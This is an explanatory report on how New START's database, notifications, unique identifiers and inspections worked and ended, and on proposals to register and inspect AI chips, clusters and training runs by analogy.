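# New START's data exchanges, notifications and unique identifiers as models for registering AI chips

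## What New START limited and what its database recorded

The United States and Russia signed New START, a nuclear arms treaty, on April 8, 2010, and it entered into force on February 5, 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019). It capped each side's long-range missiles and bombers and the warheads they carried, and it required each government to send the other a detailed list of what it had and where. Both governments stopped sending their lists in 2023 (U.S. State Department, 2025). The treaty expired in February 2026, leaving the two countries with no bilateral limit on such weapons for the first time in decades, according to Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026).

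Some writers on AI governance have asked whether rival states could track each other's AI chips much as the United States and Russia tracked each other's missiles. An AI chip is a processor specialised for training and running large AI models. A cluster is a group of these chips connected so that they can work on one task. A training run is the computation that produces a model, usually measured by its total number of arithmetic operations. Proposals tend to start by counting chips because they are physical objects. An algorithm or a finished model fits on a disk and can be copied in minutes, whereas advanced chips are made in a small number of factories, and a developer needs tens of thousands of them to train a leading model. How much a chip registry could borrow from New START depends on what the treaty's records contained.

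### The three limits

Article II of the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* gave each side seven years, until February 2018, to come down to three ceilings:

- 700 deployed intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs, launched from land), submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) and heavy bombers
- 1,550 warheads on those missiles and bombers
- 800 launchers and heavy bombers, deployed and non-deployed together

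Within those totals each government chose its own mix of forces.

A missile counts as deployed only when it sits in an operational launcher, such as a silo or a submarine's launch tube. If a crew lifts the missile out for maintenance, both missile and launcher become non-deployed, and the owner has to report the change. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, written for the Senate, says the third ceiling is meant to prevent "break out". Without it, a state could meet the first two limits, keep hundreds of empty launchers, and reload them quickly as soon as it left the treaty.

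The third ceiling counted deployed and non-deployed launchers together, so it limited how many empty launchers a country could keep but did not ban them. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Data Shows Detail About Final Phase of US New START* describes how the United States cut its deployed ICBMs from 450 to 400. The Air Force removed 50 missiles but kept their silos "warm", ready to be reloaded. This lowered the count under the first ceiling by 50 but left the count under the third unchanged. No ceiling applied to the 50 removed missiles, because the treaty did not limit non-deployed missiles. The United States still had to list them in the database, which therefore covered more than the limits did.

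The *Analysis* describes a "warhead" as a unit of account, not a physical item. For a missile, the treaty counted the reentry vehicles actually mounted on it, a reentry vehicle being the part that survives the fall back through the atmosphere. (The earlier START treaty of 1991 had instead assigned a fixed number to every missile of a given type, regardless of what each one carried.) Each deployed bomber counted as one warhead. This was a compromise, because neither country kept nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers from day to day. Counting only loaded weapons would have given zero, although the bombers could collect weapons stored at or near their bases.

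Such definitions can greatly affect what a state declares. *A New START Model for Transparency in Nuclear Disarmament* (Patton, Podvig and Schell, 2013), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, filled in New START's forms for all five nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises. It estimated that China had about 240 warheads in 2012, and about 60 missiles that would count as deployed. China would still have truthfully declared zero deployed warheads, because it was thought to store its warheads apart from its missiles, and New START did not count stored warheads toward its limits. The treaty also did not cover shorter-range nuclear weapons.

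### Inside the database

Article VII of the treaty created the database. Part Two of the Protocol, the technical document attached to the treaty, specified the database's contents in nine sections.

| Section | Contents |
|---|---|
| I | General rules: symbols, coordinates, the requirement that every missile and bomber carry a unique identifier |
| II | Aggregate numbers, matching the three limits |
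| III | ICBMs, their launchers and warheads, by base and facility |
| IV | SLBMs, their launchers and warheads, by base and facility |
| V | Heavy bombers and the warheads counted for them, by base and facility |
| VI | Space launch facilities |
| VII | Technical data on missiles and mobile launchers, such as lengths and diameters |
| VIII | Features that distinguish one variant of a bomber from another |
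| IX | Other data, including which sites were open to inspection and which were not |

The totals in Section II had to equal the sum of the detailed entries in Sections III to VI. Some lines had to match by definition, such as the numbers of deployed ICBMs and deployed ICBM launchers. Checking the arithmetic would therefore reveal a careless or inconsistent declaration before anyone looked at satellite images.

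Patton and colleagues' model entry for the F.E. Warren missile base in Wyoming, with data as of September 1, 2012, illustrates the database's level of detail. The entry gives the base's name and coordinates, then lists 149 deployed Minuteman III missiles in 149 deployed silos, one non-deployed Minuteman silo, and 50 non-deployed silos for the Peacekeeper, a missile the United States no longer deployed. The line for warheads on the deployed missiles is blank in the public version. The silos are listed in groups of ten with names such as Alpha, Bravo and Charlie. Each silo has its own row, with a designation such as A-2, its coordinates, a space for a unique identifier, and the type of missile.

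The coordinates in the real exchange were coarser than those in this model. The treaty called for rounding to the nearest minute of arc, a little under two kilometres from north to south, unless that made two sites indistinguishable. Patton and colleagues took finer positions from open satellite imagery, partly to show that most of the location data was already public.

A missile entered these records when it first left its factory, a silo when its door was first installed and closed, and a submarine's launch tubes when the submarine first went into the water. Silos and tubes stayed in the records until their owner converted or destroyed them by agreed procedures, so the empty Peacekeeper silos at Warren still counted toward the 800 limit.

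Unlike silos, bombers move, so the database recorded two facts about each. A bomber was "based" at the air base that permanently supported it and "located" wherever it was at the time. A single aircraft could therefore appear twice, under one facility or two, but only the "based" entry counted toward the limits. According to the *Analysis*, US bombers awaiting destruction at Davis-Monthan Air Force Base, a storage and scrapping site in Arizona, remained "deployed" and "based" at another air base while "located" in Arizona, until they were cut up.

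Submarines were treated differently. A submarine in overhaul stayed on its home base's list even while it was in a shipyard. The two sides agreed to this because neither wanted inspectors in its shipyards, where it could not adequately protect sensitive equipment, and both accepted that satellites could generally keep track of submarines anyway.

### The timetable

The United States and Russia first exchanged site diagrams, which are maps of the facilities that inspectors might visit. These were due within 45 days of signature, in May 2010, seven months before the US Senate voted on the treaty. The first full set of data was due within 45 days of the treaty's entry into force on February 5, 2011, and had to be current as of that date. Photographs of weapon types were due by the same deadline, unless the other side already had them from the earlier START treaty.

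After that, each government had to give the other a complete update within 30 days after the end of every six-month period. According to Patton and colleagues, the next three sets of data described the forces as of September 1, 2011, March 1, 2012, and September 1, 2012. Between updates, the governments reported individual changes within five days through short notifications, which were meant to keep the database nearly current.

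Warhead numbers were the exception, because governments had to update them only in the six-monthly exchange. Each side's figure for the other's warheads could therefore be half a year old. If technicians took two reentry vehicles off a missile in April and left the missile in its silo, the other side's data would not show the change until the autumn.

### Receiving a declaration without accepting it

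A government that received the data was not agreeing that it was correct, as the *Analysis* states explicitly for the initial exchange. The database contained each side's claims in a common format, and the other side could then test them.

In nuclear safeguards, a state's declaration is correct if what it says is true, and complete if it includes everything the state should have declared. If a base's entry lists ten loaded silos, correctness means that each of those silos holds a missile, and completeness means that there is no eleventh missile somewhere else, such as in a tunnel.

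New START provided for inspections to confirm the accuracy of declared data. According to the *Analysis*, this included confirming that no undeclared items were present, but only at the inspection site. Inspectors went to places that the inspected country had declared at some point, so they could do a lot to check that its data was correct but little to check that the data covered everything in the country.

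Each side monitored the rest with national technical means, the treaty's term for a state's own satellites, radars and other remote sensors. Article X barred each side from interfering with the other's sensors or hiding things from them. The concealment ban did not apply to cover or concealment practices at ICBM bases, or to shelters that protected weapons from the weather, because forbidding those would have disrupted normal operations.

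Patton and colleagues faced the problem of completeness when they drew up their Chinese declaration, because some commentators had claimed that China was hiding large numbers of missiles underground. They responded that the US Defense Department estimated that China had one launcher for each ICBM, which suggested that it had no spare silos or vehicles from which to fire hidden missiles. Under New START, any additional launchers would also have to be declared. This argument is sensible and explains part of the value of counting launchers as well as missiles, but it relies on an outside intelligence estimate because a declaration cannot establish its own completeness.

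### What the public could see

Each government learned far more from the exchanges than it could publish. Article VII allowed either side to release data about its own forces and the aggregate totals for both countries. To publish anything else about the other's forces, it needed agreement in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the joint body that handled questions about carrying out the treaty. Without such an agreement, neither side could publish geographic coordinates, unique identifiers or site diagrams, even its own.

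This was a step back from the earlier START treaty, under which the United States gave anyone who asked a detailed unclassified account of both countries' forces. In *New START Data Exchange*, Kristensen, who tracks nuclear forces at the Federation of American Scientists, warned after the first exchange that the two governments might know more about each other while everyone else knew less. He also thought this would make it harder to draw other nuclear states into later agreements. In *New START Aggregate Numbers Released*, he noted that the first public totals were "just six numbers", three for each country.

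The table below shows the early figures. The March 2012 columns come from the U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2012), and the first US declaration, included for comparison, comes from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Strategic Arsenal Slowly Coming Down*.

| | Limit from February 2018 | US, February 5, 2011 | US, March 1, 2012 | Russia, March 1, 2012 |
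|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 700 | 882 | 812 | 494 |
| Warheads | 1,550 | 1,800 | 1,737 | 1,492 |
| Deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers | 800 | 1,124 | 1,040 | 881 |

On June 1, 2012, the U.S. State Department issued a fuller version of the fact sheet that breaks down the American totals by type. The 812 deployed missiles and bombers consisted of 449 ICBMs, 241 SLBMs and 122 bombers. Subtracting one warhead for each bomber from the warhead total leaves 1,615 on 690 missiles, or a little over two each. The deployed total also included aircraft no longer in service, since 36 of the 122 bombers were B-52Gs, a model that the Air Force had retired many years before but had not finished destroying.

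The same fact sheet gives only the three totals for Russia. American officials held the full Russian entries, base by base, but could not publish them without Russia's agreement, so outside readers could not check what made up the 494.

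## How changes were reported and checked, and how the reporting stopped

Notifications kept the database current between six-monthly updates. They were frequent because crews take missiles out of silos, move them between sites and load others all year round. The notifications travelled between two Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in the State Department in Washington and the other in the Defence Ministry in Moscow. By early 2023, when Russia stopped sending them, the State Department had counted more than 25,000 in both directions, or nearly six a day.

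### Notifications

Part Four of the Protocol lists the events that each side had to report, and an annex supplies a standard form, or "format", for each kind of message. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the negotiators reused the formats of the 1991 START treaty where they could. Each message opened with the sender, the year, a running number for that year and the format number. A lost message would therefore leave a gap in the running numbers. The sender had to complete every relevant field except those marked "if applicable". There was one format for asking what a message meant, another for clarifying or correcting one, and a free-text format for anything else.

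| Event | When the notice was due | Did it carry the identifier? |
|---|---|---|
| A solid-fuelled missile leaves its factory | At least 48 hours before | Yes |
| An item moves, or changes between deployed and non-deployed | Within 5 days after | Yes, for missiles and bombers |
| The year's plan for converting or eliminating items | Within 20 days of the start of the year | No |
| The owner intends to convert or eliminate an item | At least 30 days before work starts | Yes, for missiles and bombers |
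| That work starts or finishes | Within 5 days after each | Yes, for missiles and bombers |
| A missile launch | In advance, under a separate 1988 agreement | No |
| The arrival of an inspection team | At least 32 hours before | No |

The five-day deadline was the general rule, and the notice had to contain enough detail for the recipient to correct its own copy of the database. Advance notices had another purpose. The 48-hour warning before a missile left its factory, for example, gave the other side time to watch the site by satellite.

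A side reported a bomber's visit to another location only if it lasted more than 24 hours, and for visits abroad it named only a broad region, such as Oceania. The United States had a long-standing arrangement with Britain for sharing submarine missiles, and each transfer required a notice giving the missile's identifier and the place and date. Russia test-launched ICBMs from a range it leased in Kazakhstan, and a missile sent there stayed in the database under the Russian facility it had left.

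The negotiators also planned for weapons that did not yet exist. The owner of a new missile had to report the first prototype when it arrived at a declared facility, and later declare the missile a "new type", either after the twentieth flight test or 30 days before deployment. If one side thought the other was developing an entirely new kind of strategic weapon, it could use a dedicated format to ask whether the treaty applied. The Bilateral Consultative Commission, the treaty's joint body, would then take up the question.

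### Unique identifiers

Unique identifiers let the recipient connect a notice about a missile with earlier notices about the same missile. A notice that reported only that one missile had moved would not have allowed this. The Protocol defines a unique identifier as a non-repeating alphanumeric number that the owner has applied to an ICBM, an SLBM or a heavy bomber.

This definition does not include launchers, although summaries of the treaty are often unclear about this. The confusion probably arises partly because inspectors could not see a missile's number while it was inside a silo, so the owner had to copy the number onto the launcher or somewhere near it. That number still belonged to the missile. Silos were distinguished in the database by their designations and coordinates, which is enough for something that cannot move. Mobile launchers had no unique identifiers either.

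The 1991 START treaty required identifiers only on ICBMs for mobile launchers, which are harder to follow by satellite than missiles in silos. New START extended the requirement to every ICBM, SLBM and heavy bomber, including missiles in storage, which the treaty did not cap. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, labelling stored missiles and confining them to specified facilities was meant to reduce concern about hidden stocks.

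Each side chose how to mark its own missiles and bombers. The United States planned to use its bombers' existing tail numbers. On missiles, the number generally went on the first stage, and the owner repeated it on the outside of the canister if the missile was stored in one. The owner could not change a number after reporting it. Inspectors had the right to read the number from a spot that their escort chose.

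The treaty did not require these identifiers to be hard to copy, so a state could in principle have painted the same number on two missiles at different bases. Inspectors would have struggled to catch this, since each side could conduct only one inspection at a time on the other's territory.

The treaty added a stronger measure for some retired US bombers stored under coverings that protected them from dust and heat at Davis-Monthan Air Force Base in Arizona. Russian inspectors could read each bomber's identifier and then put their own tamper-proof seals on its weapons bays. Later teams only had to confirm that the seals were intact.

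### One missile from factory to elimination

If Russia builds a solid-fuelled ICBM at its Votkinsk plant for use in a silo, the missile becomes subject to the treaty, as a non-deployed ICBM, only when it leaves the plant. At least 48 hours before then, Russia sends a notice with the missile's type, its identifier, the plant's coordinates and the date of exit. American satellites can look for the departure, but American inspectors may not visit factories. Under the earlier 1991 treaty, the United States kept permanent monitors at Votkinsk.

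The missile then travels to a declared storage facility. The treaty allows at most 30 days for a journey between facilities, so Russia cannot keep a missile on a train indefinitely and describe it as in transit. The notice of a move reports the departure and the arrival in separate parts and includes the missile's identifier. During the journey, the United States can follow the missile only with satellites and other remote sensors. After it arrives, the database shows one more non-deployed missile at the storage facility, and an inspection team can check the number on the canister against the database.

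When a crew lowers the missile into an empty silo, both missile and silo become deployed. Russia reports this within five days, again with the identifier. The count under the 700 limit rises by one, while the count under the 800 limit stays the same because it already included the silo. The missile's warheads now count as well, but Russia does not have to report the new warhead total until the next six-monthly update. A satellite may photograph the loading if it passes over at the right time, but it cannot show how many warheads are under the nose cone. Inspectors at the base can read the copy of the identifier at the silo and, if they select this missile, count its reentry vehicles.

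Some years later, a crew removes the missile for maintenance. The missile and silo both become non-deployed, and Russia has five days to report the change and the missile's identifier. The count under the 700 limit falls by one. The notice does not include a warhead count, but it helps the United States estimate the total, because the missile's warheads no longer count as deployed. The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty*, which covers 2024, describes such notices as evidence of both large and small changes in Russia's deployed warheads. If the missile goes to a declared repair facility, inspectors can look for its identifier there.

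Finally, Russia decides to scrap the missile. Its annual plan gives only the type and number of missiles it expects to eliminate. Russia then sends three notices that include this missile's identifier: one at least 30 days before the work starts, one within five days after it starts, and one within five days after it is completed. American inspectors can visit the elimination site to confirm that the work is complete. The missile then leaves the count, but the silo is still counted until Russia eliminates or converts it.

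Russia could instead launch the missile in a test, which also eliminates it. The advance notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the expected impact area. The identifier is given only afterwards, in the notice that updates the database. According to the *Report to Congress*, the United States eliminated six Minuteman III missiles in 2024, three by test launch, two by firing them on the ground, and one by the treaty's elimination procedures.

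The United States now has a dated history of one missile, and each entry limits what Russia can plausibly claim about it next. If inspectors read the missile's unique identifier at a silo when the database lists it at a repair facility, there has been either a mistake or a violation.

### What inspectors could test

Each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. Ten were "Type One" inspections, at bases for ICBMs, missile submarines and bombers. The other eight were "Type Two" inspections, at places such as storage and repair facilities, test ranges, elimination sites and formerly declared facilities. The State Department counted 328 inspections by both sides before inspections stopped in 2020. Nine years at the maximum rate would give 324 for the two sides together, so they appear to have used almost all of their allowance.

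The host had at least 32 hours' notice that a team was coming but did not know which site it would inspect. The team leader usually named the site within four hours of landing. At a missile base, the host then had to declare the number of reentry vehicles on each deployed missile there before the inspectors chose one missile to check. The host could cover the reentry vehicles to hide their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them.

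This order of events made a small sample useful. Suppose one in ten missiles at every base carried more warheads than declared. Inspecting one missile at random would have a 10 percent chance of finding such a missile, and inspecting ten in a year would have about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A state cheating this way would face that risk again every year.

Type Two inspections tested other parts of the database, such as the number and type of missiles in storage, or whether a missile listed as eliminated had been destroyed. To check for undeclared missiles within the site, inspectors could measure any building or container that might hold one, but could look inside only if it was large enough.

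None of this could show that a declaration was complete, because inspecting declared bases more often does not raise the chance of finding a missile in a warehouse inspectors may not enter.

The records did make it easier to search for such a missile by satellite. The treaty confined non-deployed missiles to specified facilities except in transit, so a satellite image of one stored anywhere else would be evidence of a violation, even if nobody could read its number. A hidden missile would also have to stay away from the declared facilities where crews normally store, repair and load missiles, because an inspector there might find that its number was not in the database. These constraints would make a secret force harder to maintain, though not impossible.

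### From a pause to suspension

The two governments agreed to pause inspections in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. Data exchanges and notifications continued, so each side still received the other's declarations but could no longer check them on site.

The United States sought to resume inspections in 2022. The Protocol allowed a side to exempt a facility temporarily in exceptional circumstances. The *Analysis* gives as examples an air base supporting a military operation and a site damaged in a natural disaster, and notes that both sides agreed such exemptions should be infrequent. In August 2022 Russia used the provision to exempt all of its inspectable facilities at once. It argued that Western sanctions and travel restrictions prevented its own inspectors from working in the United States on equal terms.

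President Vladimir Putin announced on February 21, 2023, that Russia was suspending the treaty. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), he cited British and French nuclear weapons and Western efforts to inflict a "strategic defeat" on Russia in Ukraine. Russia sent its formal notice on February 28 and stopped all treaty notifications the same day, one day before the date the next six-monthly data would have described. Russia said it would still observe the treaty's numerical limits.

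The United States told Russia on March 14 that the suspension was legally invalid and that Russia remained bound by the treaty. Russia disagreed. The *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) argued that American policy, including on missile defence, had changed the security situation, and that the United States had itself committed a "material breach". The treaty allowed either side to withdraw on three months' notice, but Russia did not withdraw.

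The United States responded in steps that it called lawful countermeasures. It withheld its six-monthly data from March 2023 and its notifications from June 1. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit, it also denied Russia inspections of US nuclear bases. Exchanges under the treaty had therefore stopped in both directions more than two and a half years before it expired. Both governments said in 2023 that they would continue to announce missile launches under the 1988 agreement, which does not depend on New START.

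### Missing data and the warhead limit

In the American view, Russia broke the treaty's reporting rules by withholding data and refusing inspections. The evidence that it also exceeded the treaty's limits is much weaker.

Russia's last declaration, for September 1, 2022, listed 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit, so even routine work could have put Russia over. For example, a submarine might return from long maintenance and take on loaded missiles before crews had removed warheads elsewhere. The notifications and the next data update would previously have helped the United States spot this.

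The *Report to Congress* says with high confidence that Russia undertook no "large-scale activity" above the limits in 2024. It adds that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and "may have exceeded" it by a small number at times. The State Department could not certify that Russia had complied, but it did not find that Russia had built up a force large enough to threaten US national security. According to NTI, the United States could not confirm Russia's compliance with the warhead limit in three consecutive annual reports, although it had detected no breakout from the treaty's limits.

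These findings roughly indicate what the exchanges had contributed, since without them American intelligence could apparently rule out a large build-up but not a small excess. As the *Report to Congress* acknowledges, restoring the exchanges would not have removed all the doubt, because even a truthful warhead declaration described only one day in every six months. The assessment covers less than two years without data, and estimates that start from an old declaration are likely to become less reliable as crews move and reload more missiles.

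### Expiry and what has followed

In September 2025 Putin proposed that both sides keep to the treaty's numerical limits for a year after it expired. The offer did not include a return to data exchanges or inspections, so accepting it would have kept the limits without the means of checking them. The United States sent no formal reply. New START expired on February 5, 2026. That day President Donald Trump wrote that American experts should work on a "new, improved and modernized Treaty" (Cyprus Mail, *Trump rejects Putin offer of one-year extension of New START deployment limits*, 2026).

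For a few days it was unclear whether an informal arrangement would replace New START. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) describes reports that negotiators in Abu Dhabi had discussed observing the limits for another six months. Sergey Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, said on February 11 that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. Later that month a journalist asked Christopher Yeaw, the State Department official responsible for arms control, whether the two countries had a "gentlemen's agreement" to observe them. He said he knew of none, according to Antiwar.com's *State Department Official*.

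Negotiations on a replacement had still not begun by late September, when the Kremlin's spokesman said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). On November 19, Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026) and no timetable for negotiations (Lotz, *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*, 2026). As of early December 2026, neither Washington nor Moscow had announced any plan to resume exchanging the treaty's data or to readmit inspectors.

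## Proposals to declare AI chips, clusters and training runs

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives the most detailed translation of nuclear record-keeping into rules for AI chips. It describes a hypothetical agreement under which states would report their most advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to an international organisation. Each chip would have a unique identifier, which states would report along with the chip's location and technical specification. States would update these reports regularly. They could keep data-centre chips only at factories, data centres, storage sites and sites for destroying old chips, or in transit between them for a limited time.

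New START restricted stored missiles in much the same way. Baker's scheme borrows from both the treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons.

The scheme supports the claim that governments could verify a count of AI chips mainly with methods they have already accepted for nuclear weapons and materials. Baker writes that it "is not a policy suggestion", so it leaves open whether governments should want such a count.

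### Keeping the register complete

A chip at an undeclared site must have either left its factory unregistered or later left a declared site. Baker's scheme is meant to block both routes.

Instruments on the chip-making machines at each factory would record output. Inspectors would look for hidden machines, check the factory's orders for materials, and watch the gates for undeclared shipments. Baker's scheme is stricter here than New START, which kept inspectors out of missile factories.

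Cameras would then monitor the chips in transit and at declared sites. An owner might claim to have melted down an old chip but secretly keep it. Inspectors could attend the destruction, or the agreement could require owners to store old chips until they were too outdated to matter. Storage would be little use for missiles, which can stay in service for decades.

This reasoning is sound for chips made after monitoring starts, and only a few factories can make the most advanced ones. Governments would have to find chips sold before then by other means, because no inspector would have seen them leave the factory.

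### Checking declared chips by random sample

Under Baker's proposal, inspectors at a data centre would pick identifiers at random from the site's list, and the operator would have to produce the matching chips. Baker takes this idea from Yonadav Shavit, who proposed it in 2023 as part of a system for verifying compliance with rules on AI training. To stop an operator from claiming that it shipped a missing chip elsewhere the day before, the agreement could require sites to hold every chip for a minimum period before sending it on.

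Inspectors would not have to check many chips to find a large gap. If a share *p* of the declared chips is missing and inspectors check *n* at random, the probability that they find at least one gap is about

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose a state declares 100,000 chips at a site but has secretly removed 1,000 of them, so that *p* is 1 percent. Each check has a 99 percent chance of finding the chip in place. The chance that all 300 checks find the chip in place is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so inspectors have about a 95 percent chance of discovering the removal.

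The required sample depends on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the size of the site. The same 300 checks would work as well on a million chips if 10,000 were missing. But a secret project needs a certain number of chips, and that number is a smaller share of a larger total, so the project gets harder to catch as the total grows. If 1,000 chips are missing out of a million, 300 checks have only about a 26 percent chance of finding one of them, and inspectors would need about 3,000 checks to get back to 95 percent.

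Baker estimated how many chips inspectors would have to examine worldwide, assuming that a serious violation would take between 10,000 and 100,000 chips running for a year. If there were 2.5 billion chips in the world, a deliberately high figure, inspectors would have to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 a year for a 90 percent chance of detecting a violation. Baker estimates that the IAEA already examines about 140,000 items a year in its inventories of nuclear sites. Baker calls these calculations extremely rough, but they suggest that sampling would not be impossibly expensive.

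*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes a simpler check, in which inspectors list the identifiers they find at a data centre and compare them with the declared inventory. It calls New START's 18 inspections a year "a suggestive precedent" because the treaty allowed a limited number of structured visits to count specific hardware.

The number of visits matters as well as the number of chips checked on each. If inspectors made 18 visits a year and checked 300 chips each time, they would examine 5,400 chips. If those chips were drawn at random from a national stock of a million, inspectors would have about a 95 percent chance of detecting a loss of only 550. But 18 visits do not produce a random national sample, because inspectors check chips only at the sites they visit. A state could take all the missing chips from one data centre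 and hope that inspectors went elsewhere, as a state under New START could have hoped they would visit a different missile base.

These calculations apply only to declared chips. Inspectors draw their sample from the register, so even a large sample cannot include a chip that nobody declared. Baker therefore adds a second check, in which inspectors pick chips they find in the server rooms and look for their identifiers in the register. This could reveal undeclared chips at a declared data centre, but not an undeclared data centre. Inspectors faced the same limit under New START.

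### Registering clusters

A register of every AI chip would include many held in numbers too small, or spread too widely, to train a powerful model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes registering clusters instead. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns that AI much more capable than humans could cause human extinction. Their draft treaty, led at first by the United States and China, would stop the development of such AI. This goes much further than New START, which limited weapons that both sides intended to keep.

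The draft covers any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast enough connections between them, or work on a task together. H100s often come in servers of eight, so the draft would cover three such servers in the same building but not two.

Each state would have 120 days after the treaty enters into force to find its covered clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register to a new international body. The register would list each cluster's location, the type and quantity of its chips, the connections between them, and their serial numbers or other identifiers "where available". States would send a full update at least every 90 days, twice as often as under New START.

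Governments would find chips already in circulation by combining supply-chain records, mandatory reports, electricity data, whistleblowers and their own intelligence. The draft also makes it harder to hide chips by falsely reporting them damaged, because a broken chip would count as a working one until the international body had certified its destruction. New START treated empty missile silos similarly.

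The draft's rules on moving chips differ more sharply from New START. A state would have to give at least 14 days' notice of any planned transfer, even within its own borders, and wait for the international body's approval. New START usually required only a report after the move. Requiring approval is understandable in a treaty meant to prevent a technology from being developed at all, but it would make the register much harder for governments to accept.

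### Declaring training runs

The draft also sets rules for training runs according to the total number of arithmetic operations they use.

| Size of training run | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No report or approval |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Report in advance; inspectors must approve and may monitor the run |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited, unless the international body grants an exception |

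Before a run in the middle band began, the state would have to provide the training code, the data and an estimate of the total operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. A lower ceiling of 10²³ operations would apply to further training of existing models, many of which anyone can already download.

The upper limit is low by current standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher and colleagues chose a limit below this partly because better training methods can produce a more capable model with the same number of operations.

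These limits roughly determine the size at which states must register a cluster. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format that the draft uses, so 16 can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. Running continuously at full speed, they would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴. Real training runs are slower because chips rarely sustain full speed.

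An owner with 16 H100s therefore could not carry out a prohibited run in any useful time without connecting them to other chips, which would create a cluster that the state had to register. The same owner could exceed the reporting threshold in a week or two, so the register would help to enforce the ban much more than the duty to report smaller runs.

A training run is an event, so it has no close equivalent in New START's database of missiles and bombers. The nearest parallel is probably the advance notice of a missile launch. Scher and colleagues instead compare their limits with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped the explosive power of underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

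### How much the proposals owe to New START

For their register of clusters, Scher and colleagues cite the 1991 START treaty, under which the two sides exchanged the coordinates and site diagrams of their declared weapons. They also cite the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, whose parties exchanged lists of their capital ships and tonnage. Elsewhere, they mention New START as an example of a treaty that left verification to the parties.

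The link is looser still in *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which compares five sets of security agreements, including the START treaties. The paper lists data exchange among the treaties' powers but does not explain how the exchanges worked. It suggests that an AI agreement between the United States and China could draw on "some of the promising provisions" of the START treaties, without specifying which. It also warns that a two-party agreement may break down when relations worsen, as New START did after Russia invaded Ukraine.

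Wasil, Reed and colleagues cite the IAEA's system for tracking nuclear material and an American law on tracing packages of prescription drugs as precedents for tracking individual chips. The idea of numbering chips may therefore not have come from arms control.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes unique identifiers and a chip registry for the United States and its allies. The proposal combines the model of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with existing controls on chip exports. Chip makers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer of an advanced chip from the factory to its destruction. Belfield thinks the registry could begin, at a minimum, with reports from six companies: Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

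In a second phase, auditors would check random entries in the registry. If a chip had disappeared, its last recorded holder would be responsible, so each company would have a reason to check its customers. Later chips might include hardware that confirmed their location. Eventually the allies would withhold advanced chips from states that did not accept international safeguards on AI.

Belfield attributes the registry idea to a series of papers from 2023 and 2024, several of them about chip smuggling. Such a registry can closely resemble New START's database, with numbered items, known locations and a record of every move, but its purpose is almost the opposite. Under New START, two rivals gave each other information about their own weapons, while the allies in Belfield's proposal would share information among themselves, in part to keep chips away from a rival. China would have no reason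 to contribute unless it could gain access to chips by doing so. Belfield suggests that export restrictions could loosen for a country whose assurances the allies could verify.

The table below matches New START's instruments with their closest AI counterparts. "Inference" marks a counterpart, or a link with New START, that the proposals do not set out.

| New START instrument | AI counterpart | Basis |
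|---|---|---|
| Database entry for a base | Register entry for a cluster, with its location, chips and connections | Proposed by Scher and colleagues, citing the 1991 START treaty |
| Full exchange every six months | Full update at least every 90 days | Proposed by Scher and colleagues; link with New START is an inference |
| Notice of a change within five days | Notice at least 14 days before a transfer | Proposed by Scher and colleagues; link with New START is an inference |
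| Notice of a change within five days | Notice within five days after a cluster grows or shrinks | Inference |
| Identifier on each missile and bomber | Identifier on each chip | Proposed by Baker, Wasil and colleagues and Belfield |
| Inspection of a declared base | Check of chip identifiers against the declared list | Proposed by Baker and by Wasil and colleagues, who cite New START's inspections |

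### Chip location checks in American law

The US Chip Security Act, a bill to stop the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China, is the closest thing to a chip register now before a legislature. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. The bill, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Secretary up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips exported to or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism must make it possible to verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.

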